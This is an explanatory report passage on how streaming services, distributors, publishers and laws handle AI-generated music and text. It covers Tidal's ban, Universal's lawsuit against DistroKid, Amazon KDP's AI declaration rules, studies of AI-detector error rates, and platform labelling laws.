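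He also cites Deezer's finding that 97% of people failed its blind test. If listeners need a label to know that they should dislike a song, he argues, the label doesn't measure quality. The test is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Its main weakness is that people can reasonably care how something was made even when they can't detect the difference. Someone who buys free-range eggs needn't be able to taste the difference. Tidal's editor-in-chief, Tony Gervino, said that many subscribers don't want to hear wholly AI-generated music, according to The Next Web (2026). But that preference supports labels and an optional filter better than it supports removing the music for everyone.

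In the statement quoted in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026), Tidal accepts that songs can take time to find an audience, but says there are so many AI tracks that the artists its subscribers want to discover "get buried". This partly answers Geudens's argument, because an algorithm can learn that people skip a song only by playing it to some of them. If Tidal gave 100 trial plays to each of 80,000 new AI tracks a day, it would use up 8 million daily plays that could have gone to new human musicians.

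However, Tidal's own figures suggest that AI tracks didn't displace much human music from people's listening, since 96% of the AI tracks had no plays in three months. They could still get in the way in search results. A service could also limit how many tracks an account may upload, which would reduce the number of uploads without asking how anyone made the music. Spotify's approach to slop is closer to what Geudens wants, since it relies heavily on listeners' reactions.

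His objection is most persuasive for the about 1.1 million tagged tracks (4%) that were played on Tidal. Some of those plays may have been accidental, but others came from people who chose the song. The old policy let subscribers who disliked AI music switch it off while everyone else kept listening, and the ban removes that choice.

On royalties, the services largely agree with Geudens's description and don't see it as a criticism. YouTube says that fans' subscription money should benefit the people who make the music, and Tidal says that royalties should go to works that people produce, write and perform. Both defend musicians' income, regardless of what listeners think of the songs. Neither company gave subscribers a vote on this, though many may want their money spent that way.

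The services are also less opposed to AI music when rights-holders have agreed to it. Houghton mentions deals that will let Spotify subscribers make AI remixes, and Tidal has acknowledged a debate over whether music from licensed models should earn royalties. A generated song might sound the same with or without a licence, so a policy that treated licensed and unlicensed songs differently would have to be based on who gets paid.

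## Distributors as the first checkpoint for music

Distributors exist largely because streaming services don't want to deal with millions of musicians individually. A musician uploads a recording once, and the distributor assigns it an International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) if it doesn't have one, sends it to many services in the format each requires, collects the royalties and passes them on. Deezer or Tidal can act only on its own copy of a song, but a distributor that refuses a song keeps it off every service the distributor supplies.

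DistroKid, the biggest of these companies, says it delivers about 40% of all new music, for more than four million artists (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*).

### What checking is worth to a distributor

DistroKid charges its customers a flat fee for unlimited uploads, while other distributors keep a percentage of the royalties. The table compares the two models for three kinds of customer, using invented figures: a fee of $25 a year, a 15% share of royalties, and a cost of one cent per track to run a detector.

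| Customer | Tracks a year | Royalties | Flat-fee distributor earns | Percentage distributor earns | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 10 | $20 | $25 | $3 | $0.10 |
| Mass uploader with few listeners | 4,500 | $50 | $25 | $7.50 | $45 |
| Mass uploader with bots | 4,500 | $100,000 | $25 | $15,000 | $45 |

A distributor that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra when fraudsters succeed, so it has no reason to protect them. But checking a mass uploader's tracks costs more than the uploader pays, so the distributor does better by capping uploads, charging heavy users more or not checking at all. A distributor that takes a percentage of royalties earns little from thousands of songs that nobody plays. It has more reason to tolerate customers who use bots to inflate their streams, because it shares in the royalties, at least until a streaming service notices and withholds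 the money.

Streaming services can change this calculation by penalizing distributors for tracks that break the rules. Suppose a third of a distributor's tracks break a rule and the service catches one in ten of those. If a perfect check cost one cent per track, a penalty of 30 cents per caught track would be enough for checking every track to pay for itself. Apple's experience with penalties for manipulated streams supports this reasoning, and Apple now also holds distributors responsible for its AI tags.

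Distributors have to do more under Tidal's new rule, which forbids them to deliver fully AI-generated recordings. They may still send the same recordings to Deezer and YouTube, so a distributor that carries AI music has to identify these recordings before delivery, using either the customer's declaration or a detector. If it relies on declarations alone, it will keep these recordings off Tidal only when customers are honest. How carefully distributors check will probably depend on what Tidal does to those that make mistakes.

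Record companies are pressing distributors too. On 14 September 2026, the IFPI, the three major record companies and a number of distributors launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative. *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that members commit to checking, before they deliver a release, who their customers are, whether those customers own the rights, and whether the release carries AI-related risks. Although DistroKid was a founding member of the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, it did not join the initiative, and Universal sued it the day after the launch.

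### Universal's complaint

Universal filed its complaint in the federal court in Delaware on 15 September. It calls DistroKid an "AI-slop pipeline" (Law360, *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*) and objects that the company presents itself as an opponent of mass-produced spam while delivering it in bulk. Universal says the suit "is not about" clearly labelled AI music.

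As evidence, Universal cites accounts that release more than it thinks human artists could. It says an account called Lofi Chill released 4,562 tracks in twelve months, more than twelve a day. Chill Flow Radio released 1,901 and Mellow Vibes Radio 1,615. Universal says a technical analysis found that over 97% of the recordings from each of these last two accounts were unedited Suno output, which is plausible because unedited Suno songs are the easiest kind for detectors to recognise. Schwarzkopp gives no such percentage for Lofi Chill, and volume alone is weaker evidence because one account can release the work of many producers.

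Universal also alleges that DistroKid let customers attach the ISRCs of genuine recordings to other tracks. One example is a track called "Juice Newton", whose ISRC belongs to a recording by the singer of that name. When two companies claim the same recording on YouTube, Meta or TikTok, the platform notifies both. Universal says that DistroKid sometimes gave up its claim after such a notice but left the track on other services, because it had no system for following up.

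Four of the complaint's five claims are for copyright infringement. Universal alleges direct infringement or, failing that, responsibility for infringement by customers, and it pleads each separately for recordings made before 1972. These four claims concern sped-up and slowed-down copies, imitations of well-known songs, and mixes with unlicensed excerpts. Universal says it has found nearly 2,000 such recordings and attached a list of 1,000. Damages for the 1,000 listed recordings would range from $750,000, at the legal minimum of $750 a work, to $150 million, at the maximum of $150,000.

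The remaining claim is under a Delaware law against deceptive trade practices, and Universal's objection to undisclosed AI music seems to depend mainly on it. A song made with Suno doesn't infringe Universal's copyright in a recording merely because it is unlabelled. Universal could therefore win most of the money it wants without the court deciding anything about AI disclosure. Even on the deception claim, the court might only have to decide whether DistroKid misdescribed its own business, not whether distributors have a general duty to find out how a song was made.

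DistroKid was the first distributor to let musicians fill in Spotify's AI Credits. The credits help with customers who want to disclose their AI use, but the accounts in the complaint allegedly belong to people who don't want to disclose it.

### How much of DistroKid's music is AI

Universal uses a sample of 1,551 AI-made tracks from the first quarter of 2026 to show DistroKid's importance. Suno had generated 90.4% of them and DistroKid had distributed 75.8%. Reports differ on where the sample comes from. Boles credits the Streaming Integrity Initiative, and *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) credits the IFPI, but Schwarzkopp says that people had submitted the tracks to the SIQA charts. Schwarzkopp is probably right, because a later and slightly larger set of figures is very similar, and *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*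 (Houghton, 2026) attributes that set to SIQA.

The sample's origin matters because people who enter a chart want an audience, so they may use different distributors from fraudsters, who want to avoid attention. A rough estimate is possible only if we assume the sample is representative anyway. If a third of the tracks reaching a service are fully AI-generated, as at Apple, and DistroKid delivers half of all tracks and 75.8% of the AI ones, then about half of DistroKid's deliveries would be AI, compared with about one in six from everyone else.

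By the labels' count, DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one large streaming service between March and September, or about 65,000 a day. If each track lasts three minutes, about 400 people would have to listen for eight hours a day to keep up. Any check that covers every track therefore has to be automatic, with people reviewing only a small part.

### DistroKid's motion to dismiss

DistroKid asked the court on 4 December to dismiss the case. It called the claim that its filtering is inadequate "flat-out wrong" and said Universal had sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition".

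According to the motion, Universal identifies five instances, out of tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services had not flagged. These instances appear to concern what DistroKid did once it had reason to suspect a problem, so their number does not seem comparable to the 1,000 exhibits, which are recordings that Universal says infringe its rights.

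DistroKid also argues that its flat fee gives it no reason to welcome bad actors, because it earns nothing from extra uploads. This is partly convincing, since losing a thousand mass uploaders who each paid $25 a year would cost it $25,000 a year. But it may still have little reason to look for them. *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Universal alleges a further motive, that upload volume raised DistroKid's market value. In July the investment firm CVC agreed to buy a majority stake at a valuation of $2 billion. DistroKid advertises its share of all new music, which mass uploads would increase even if nobody played them, but there is no public evidence that CVC paid more because of them.

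DistroKid also argues that inflated streams would benefit Universal more than any distributor, because Universal holds about 35% of the recorded music market. This is hard to reconcile with a shared royalty pool. If bots accounted for 1.7% of all plays (the upper estimate from Deezer's figures) and the service paid royalties on them, a company with 35% of the genuine plays would lose about €595,000 from a €100 million pool. Universal would gain only if the bots were playing its songs.

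The accusation about rivalry has more substance. DistroKid says that Universal owns competing distributors, including CD Baby and FUGA, and that the same objections would apply to them. Universal may well want to weaken a competitor, but its allegations could still be true.

At this stage, a US court generally assumes that the facts alleged in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. DistroKid's denial that its filtering is poor will therefore probably matter more later, if the case continues. Universal's response is due on 15 January 2027 and DistroKid's next brief on 5 February.

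In a similar case, Universal and two other companies sued Believe and TuneCore in November 2024 for at least $500 million, mainly over sped-up and remixed copies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged ‘industrial-scale’ copyright infringement*. The companies settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms, so other distributors learned little about how much checking the law requires of them.

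### The October takedowns

In the weeks after Universal sued, independent musicians began reporting that their songs had vanished from streaming services. Press reports name only a few of them:

- McGwire lost six songs and, like others, says he heard nothing from DistroKid until he asked. One song came down over an uncleared sample, but he says the track he had supposedly sampled came out two years after his own.
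- Insane Ian, a comedy musician with 588 monthly listeners on Spotify, complained that a track disappeared without comment, according to Schlinger (2026), in *DistroKid mistet angeblich nicht nur AI-Slop aus*.
- Josh Sahunta, from Nashville, had his royalties frozen and got no explanation of what he had allegedly infringed, according to ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026).

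Houghton adds that other artists reported losing acoustic originals, cover versions they were paying to license through DistroKid, and recordings in the public domain. Many notices named Universal as the complainant and offered no way to dispute the removal.

Amanda Ferri, a DistroKid vice president, said the company had removed "a very small number" of recordings in response to Universal's claims. She said it regretted the disruption and was working to minimise it. DistroKid gave no total, but removing all of the nearly 2,000 recordings that Universal says it has identified would affect about 0.01% of a catalogue of 20 million. Even that small a share could include many wrongly accused musicians, and nobody has published a count of them.

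DistroKid attributed the removals to claims by Universal, and the only detailed reason given, in McGwire's case, was about a sample. The documented cases therefore don't show a failure of AI detection, as some commentators believed. Gouveia (2026), for example, wrote in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that the software can't tell who is human and so deletes real artists. Proof that a person played every note wouldn't settle a copyright claim, because human-made music can still infringe. McGwire's release dates are much better evidence. If they are right, he can't have sampled the later track, although both songs might contain the same older sound, or the later artist might have sampled him.

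The takedowns are therefore poor evidence of how often detectors mistake human-made music for AI-generated music. They do show what a musician can expect when a distributor removes music before explaining why, and a wrong AI flag could lead to the same process.

A distributor facing a lawsuit has good financial reasons to work this way. Let F be the yearly fee it loses if it wrongly removes a song and the customer leaves, D the damages if it wrongly keeps one, and p the probability that the song infringes. Removal is the cheaper choice when

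pD ≥ (1 − p)F, or p ≥ F/(F + D).

With a $25 fee and the minimum damages of $750, that means removing any song with at least a 3.2% chance of infringing. With damages of $150,000, the threshold falls below 0.02%. Not every infringing song leads to a lawsuit, and angry musicians can damage a company's reputation, so the thresholds should be higher. But a fee of $25 a year also can't fund much investigation. The producer Jesse Cannon told The Verge that, according to former employees he had spoken to, DistroKid considers customer service a waste of profits. This account is second-hand, but it fits the incentives.

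### The figures the labels want

DistroKid could replace many of these estimates with actual numbers. Nehrkorn (2026) reports in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen* that on 14 October, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to enforce a subpoena they had served on DistroKid in September. They want monthly totals of the tracks that DistroKid's detection software analysed, how many it flagged as AI, and what those songs earned. They also want to know which detection tools DistroKid uses.

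The request is part of the labels' separate case against Suno, which they accuse of training its models on their recordings without permission. Suno's defence is fair use, a US rule that allows some unlicensed copying, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original works. The labels say that Suno doesn't track where its songs go after download, and that DistroKid is a unique source because it does its own measurement of AI content. They also say that DistroKid has not handed over any documents. DistroKid considers the figures irrelevant to a dispute about training, but has told reporters that it will cooperate with the legal process.

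The royalty figures would be the most useful to the court because they would show how much of the shared pool went to AI tracks. Upload counts are much weaker evidence of harm, since many of the songs may never be played. The data could also help Suno. Apple found that AI music accounted for less than 0.5% of listening, and if DistroKid's flagged songs earned similarly little, the labels would find it harder to show that Suno's output is displacing their music.

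Apple says it has already given the parties comparable evidence, a spreadsheet of tracks that its detector identified as Suno's, with play counts, according to PayAuthors' *Apple asks a court to quash Suno's deposition subpoena* (2026). Apple's data cover songs from many distributors on a single service, whereas DistroKid's follow one distributor's songs across many services. Comparing the two companies' results for the same songs would show how often their detectors disagree, but not which one was right.

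The figures could matter in Delaware too. If DistroKid's software flagged a song as AI and DistroKid delivered it with no AI credit, the company could hardly claim that it didn't suspect the song was AI. The subpoena, as reported, doesn't cover how many of the flagged songs customers had declared as AI. That number would be the most informative one for disclosure, because it would give the first direct estimate of how many uploaders don't declare their use of AI.

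The court hasn't yet decided the fair-use question in the original Suno case, which began in June 2024 and covers about 560 recordings. On 30 October, Suno asked for a pause in a second suit, over more than 60,000 recordings, until the court rules on that question (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). Apple has objected to giving further testimony on subjects such as its licensing talks with Universal and Sony (Boles, *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing*, 2026). It also kept its statements about its detector out of the open court file, so much of the best evidence about AI music may reach the judges but not the public.

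## Books, articles and other text on publishing platforms

Self-published books pass through fewer companies than songs do before reaching the public. On Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, an author uploads a manuscript and a cover, and Amazon sells the book in its own store. The same company therefore asks the author about AI use, keeps the answer and decides what readers see.

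### What authors have to tell Amazon

Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to declare any AI-generated text, images (including cover art) or translations. A chapter that a model drafted counts as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author wrote the chapter and used AI to correct or refine it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and doesn't ask for a declaration. Authors can also brainstorm with AI without declaring it.

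The rule therefore depends on who produced the first version, which nobody can tell from the finished book. Detectors work from the finished text, so their results don't match Amazon's categories. GPTZero, a commercial detector, labels human writing "AI written" if AI has rewritten it, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026).

| How the text was made | Declaration to Amazon | Likely verdict of a detector |
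|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, the author rewrites heavily | Required | Could be human or mixed |
| The author drafts, AI polishes every sentence | Apparently not required | Could be AI |
| AI suggests the plot, the author writes | Not required | Human |
| AI translates a human novel | Required | Probably human |

The last row relies on a small test in which human-written newspaper articles were still classified as human-written after machine translation. Amazon could use a detector to choose which books to investigate, but a positive result wouldn't prove that an author had broken the rule.

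Amazon introduced the rule in September 2023 and hasn't changed it since. After another site reported that the rule had become stricter, *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the live page with 94 archived copies. Its publisher, Entangled Text, sells AI writing software.

Amazon has tightened its limits on new titles. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon set a limit of three a day in 2023, though the company said it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers". *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Amazon replaced this with a limit of ten titles in 2025, and then with two per format per week from 21 September 2026. An author can still release the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardbacks. Publishers who regularly need more can ask for an exception.

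The new limit allows 104 new e-books a year, compared with 1,095 under the limit of three a day. That is still far more than most people could write, but it would affect someone like "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. Publishing them all from one account would now take almost two years. The cap does not affect an author who publishes one undeclared AI novel a month.

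Readers can't see the declaration. When Amazon first added the question to its upload form, the small publisher Luminare Press (2023) thought the company was only gathering information. Three years later, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) still describes a store without AI labels, where readers voice their suspicions in reviews. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category.

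Some of these reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Others cite better evidence, such as an author who doesn't appear to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. A shopper who looks only at the star rating could miss these accusations. The book with the most accusations had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

### What got books removed

In August 2023 the publishing commentator Jane Friedman found books on Amazon that carried her name but weren't hers, and she suspected that AI had written them. Amazon at first asked whether she had trademarked her name, then removed the books after she made the case public. Later that month, mushroom experts warned about foraging guides that appeared to be AI-written and could lead someone to eat a poisonous species. Amazon took some of them down after press reports.

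As with the fake song on Blaze Foley's page, disclosing the use of AI would have solved neither problem. Amazon's guidelines already ban descriptions that mislead customers and content that typically disappoints them, so Amazon can remove a guidebook on either ground without establishing whether a person or AI wrote it.

In a 2026 case, suspected AI use was itself the reason for withdrawing a book. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette published it in Britain that November. Readers had begun to question the writing, and the founder of the detection company Pangram ran a test that suggested AI had generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. In March 2026 The New York Times took its own evidence to Hachette. The publisher cancelled the American edition a day later, The Washington Times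 (2026) reported, and also withdrew the book in Britain.

Hachette asks its authors to disclose AI use, according to a statement relayed in *Don't Use AI To 'Write' Your Books, You Losers!* (Donaldson, 2026). Ballard denies using AI and says an editor was responsible for the passages in question. Her denial and the detector's result could both be correct, because a detector can't identify who added the AI text. One commentator quoted by Publishers Weekly (2026) complained that Hachette had cancelled her "without a chance to defend herself". Hachette said it had carried out a thorough review, but the book had already gone through a publisher and been on sale for four months before a newspaper prompted the decision.

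### How other gatekeepers responded

Other publishers and archives have mostly avoided having to decide whether a given text is AI-written:

- *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in February 2023 after hundreds of AI-written stories had arrived within weeks. It reopened the following month. The editors' problem was the time it took to read them, since the stories were generally too poor to publish.
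- Editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule in August 2025 that lets administrators quickly delete pages that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed. They look for obvious signs, such as references to works that don't exist or sentences addressed to the chatbot's user.
- arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted review articles and position papers in computer science in October 2025. It now expects a journal or conference to have accepted them first. AI had made such papers quick to produce, and volunteers could no longer check them all.
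- *Wired* and *Business Insider* withdrew articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in August 2025, after another editor had become suspicious of her pitches. The writer appears not to have existed. Checking her identity before publication would have been more useful than analysing her prose.
- Rakuten Kobo, a rival of Amazon in e-books, has turned down 45% of the titles that people tried to upload. Its head, Michael Tamblyn, said that this left his team more time for human authors, as Holloway reports.

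These rules rely on volume, visible errors, outside review or identity. They will also catch some human work, such as a good survey paper that no journal has considered yet, but the author knows what to do about it, which is often not true of someone whose work a detector has flagged for AI use.

### Why text leaves so little evidence

A language model produces the same letters and words that a person could type, without the kind of traces that a music generator's decoder leaves in the sound. A detector therefore has to rely on patterns in word choice and arrangement. People can pick up those patterns from reading AI text, and models can be trained to avoid them.

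Pasting a chatbot's answer into a manuscript removes any signed record of where the text came from. A text watermark can survive pasting, but only if the generator added one, and rewriting weakens it.

Authors and editors also routinely revise text before publication, and either may use AI for a few sentences. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research on stories that people wrote with a model. Detectors did poorly when the authorship switched often, the passages were short, or a person had edited the AI's sentences.

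Length matters because each sentence is only weak evidence of whether AI wrote the text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors on texts that included product reviews of around 100 words and passages of under 50, which tend to be harder to classify than articles or extracts from novels. Text platforms may have to judge a two-line comment, whereas music platforms usually have a few minutes of audio to analyse.

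Books are therefore the easiest kind of text to check, since a novel gives a detector hundreds of passages to examine. Even then, the detector can't produce proof, and an accused author has nothing specific to rebut. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, whereas an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score.

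### How often detectors accuse human writers

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on ordinary prose. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words that established writers had published before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), including 10% of the fiction. Each detector caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models had written from a short prompt.

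The detectors did worse when Epoch AI gave a model five passages by an author and asked it to imitate the style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, they missed between 24% and 29%. Anyone with samples of their own writing could use this method, so a detector that rarely mislabels human writing as AI-generated can still miss AI text produced this way.

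If the 495 passages were independent, finding zero errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a platform that checked a million human posts would wrongly flag 6,000. The writers were also well-known professionals, so the test doesn't show how often people writing in a second language would be wrongly flagged.

That concern goes back to a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. They measured false positives on documents from 2018 to 2022, which AI is unlikely to have written.

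| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged: original | After a native speaker's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A detector that flags every human text is useless at that setting, whoever wrote the text. The edits are more informative because they show that the detectors were responding to style. After a human editor improved the English, one detector became less likely to label the text AI-generated and another became more likely to, although people had written both versions. But the study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show how much of the error comes from writing in a second language and how much from academic prose.

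Evidence on a commercial detector is much more favourable. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays of 250 to 500 words from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. The detector flagged virtually none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, likewise reported a gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

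The bias against second-language writers therefore seems to be a fault of particular detectors and short samples rather than inherent to AI detection. A platform that picks a detector because it is free could still do serious harm to its non-native writers. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can accept and then look for a detector that meets that limit. In their tests, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5%.

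Human judges wouldn't necessarily be fairer than AI detectors. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers could often recognise AI essays but were much less accurate than commercial detectors. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality and whether AI had actually written them, and applicants who were wrongly suspected would never have found out.

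### Undisclosed AI in books and newspapers

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurement for books in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and calculated the share of each book's passages that Pangram did not classify as human-written.

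| AI text found | Share of books | Share of early sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to 25% of passages | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

*'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a group of books, over 2,000 of which were more than half AI-generated. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

The middle row is the least reliable, because a single flagged passage is enough to put a book there. Pangram's reported false positive rate is 0.04%. If a human-written novel had 200 passages and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%. The same novel would need more than 50 false flags to reach the bottom row by mistake. That is practically impossible by chance, though an author's unusual style might trigger the same error repeatedly.

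The sample also leaves out books that hardly sold, so it doesn't show what share of everything people upload is AI-generated. Demand for the books that did sell appears to be real. Novels with more than 25% AI text accounted for almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about a fifth by the second quarter of 2026. AI music's share of listening on Apple Music is far smaller. A visible label could therefore cost some novelists who use AI a substantial income.

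"None disclosed" means that readers could see no disclosure. Some of the authors may have ticked Amazon's AI declaration box, which currently has little downside for them because it doesn't lead to a label. Only Amazon could compare its declarations with a detector's results and work out how many authors don't declare AI use.

Newspapers also rarely disclose AI use. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram classified 9.1% of the articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200, 186 came from newspapers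 with no public policy on AI.

Two of the researchers work for Pangram, but the team also checked its results with GPTZero. The two detectors agreed on 98% of a sample that Pangram had classified as human and 78% of a sample that it had classified as AI-generated. Some of the disagreement probably comes from articles that mix human and AI text. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but undisclosed AI text in newspapers would be rare only if the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

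### Letting a detector write the label

Substack, which hosts newsletters, added a button on 21 July 2026 that runs the detector Pangram on a post and shows readers the percentage of text it identifies as AI-generated, as McPhee (2026) reports in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*. The button works only on texts of more than 100 words, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. Substack told 404 Media that scans don't affect whether it recommends a post, and that writers can switch them off or remove a result they consider wrong. These options protect writers from false accusations, but writers can also switch off scans to hide AI text.

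The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, went further and replaced self-disclosure with automatic labels in July 2026 (EA Forum, 2026). Under the earlier rule, people who had used AI only for research added unnecessary notices, while others posted barely edited AI text and claimed to have revised it thoroughly. The site now labels posts by their Pangram score, on four levels that range from no label to almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that posts with small amounts of AI text get no label, and authors can dispute the label they receive.

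Writers can also see the label while the post is still a draft. This lets them contest a mistaken label before anyone reads the post, but it also lets them reword AI-generated text until the label disappears. Public watermark detectors have the same weakness. This weakness probably matters little on a forum where a label discourages some readers, and would matter much more on Amazon, where a label could reduce sales.

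### Certifying the human author

Some writers' organisations certify books written by people instead of labelling AI-generated ones. The Authors Guild, an American association of professional writers, introduced its Human Authored mark in 2025. An author registers a book, states that a person wrote the text and signs a licence to use the mark. In November 2026 the Writers' Union of Canada opened the scheme to its almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Members may use AI for supporting work such as research and outlining.

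The mark shows that an identifiable author has made a promise about a particular book. It doesn't verify how the book was written, since the scheme relies on the author's statement rather than an inspection of drafts. This is self-disclosure again, but with the opposite incentive, because a dishonest author has to make a false statement to gain something. A signed licence lets the Guild take legal action against that author if somebody can prove the statement false. Ballard could have signed in good faith if, as she says, an editor added the AI text.

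As with Content Credentials, a missing mark means little while most human work doesn't carry one. Lynch (2026) reports in *The detection wars* that Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, considers certification a low priority and is more concerned about due process for writers accused of using AI.

Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use to their publisher. Readers get no label under this contract, but a publisher can ask to see drafts and correspondence before a book goes to print. Amazon could hardly do this for every self-published author.

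## Labelling laws and what they require of platforms

Until recently, nearly all platforms could decide for themselves whether to disclose AI-generated content, because the laws on hosting other people's work dealt with illegal material, and an AI-generated song or book is usually legal with or without a label. Most countries still leave that decision to the company for self-published novels. Amazon, for example, asks authors about AI but does not show readers their answers.

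### Why platforms had a choice

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed by an AI-generated video can sue the person who made it, but generally not the platform. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a platform may delete AI content or leave it up. The protection doesn't extend to intellectual property claims. It probably doesn't cover a wrong AI label either, because the label is the platform's own statement.

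The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 contains a separate safe harbour for copyright. A service that hosts users' files avoids damages if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material promptly after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. A notice must identify a copyrighted work, which is why the producer's tag in "Heart on My Sleeve" was useful to Universal.

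The European Union has a similar exemption for hosts that don't know about illegal content and act quickly once they do. It is now part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also bars governments from making platforms monitor everything users upload.

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* further limited the copyright liability of companies that carry other people's material. Cox, an internet provider, had received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled that knowing about customers' infringement isn't enough to make a company liable for contributing to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court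 Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the company must have intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can show only if the company encouraged it or tailored its service to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep a broader test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

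Cox sold internet connections, so a service that stores, recommends and pays for songs can't assume that a court would treat it as leniently. The ruling doesn't change the law on direct infringement, one of Universal's claims against DistroKid. But the ruling makes it harder to hold any intermediary liable merely because it should have known what its customers were doing.

### Who has to do what

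The newer laws impose duties because content is AI-generated, whether or not it is otherwise illegal. They differ most in whether those duties fall on the company behind the generator, the person who uploads the content or the platform.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | What they must show or keep | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies offering generators | Synthetic audio, images, video or text | Machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
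| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI | Deepfakes; some text on matters of public interest | Label that people can perceive | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| EU DSA, Article 35 | Very large platforms | Systemic risks, including from deepfakes | Prominent marking, as one possible measure | August 2023 for the first platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labelling Measures | Generators, app stores, platforms and uploaders | AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible label and metadata | 1 September 2025 | Depends on other laws |
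| India's IT Rules | Large social platforms, with lighter duties for others | Realistic synthetic content | Uploader's declaration, a check of it, and a label | 20 February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' content |
| California, generators | Anyone offering a public generator | AI-generated images, video or audio | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
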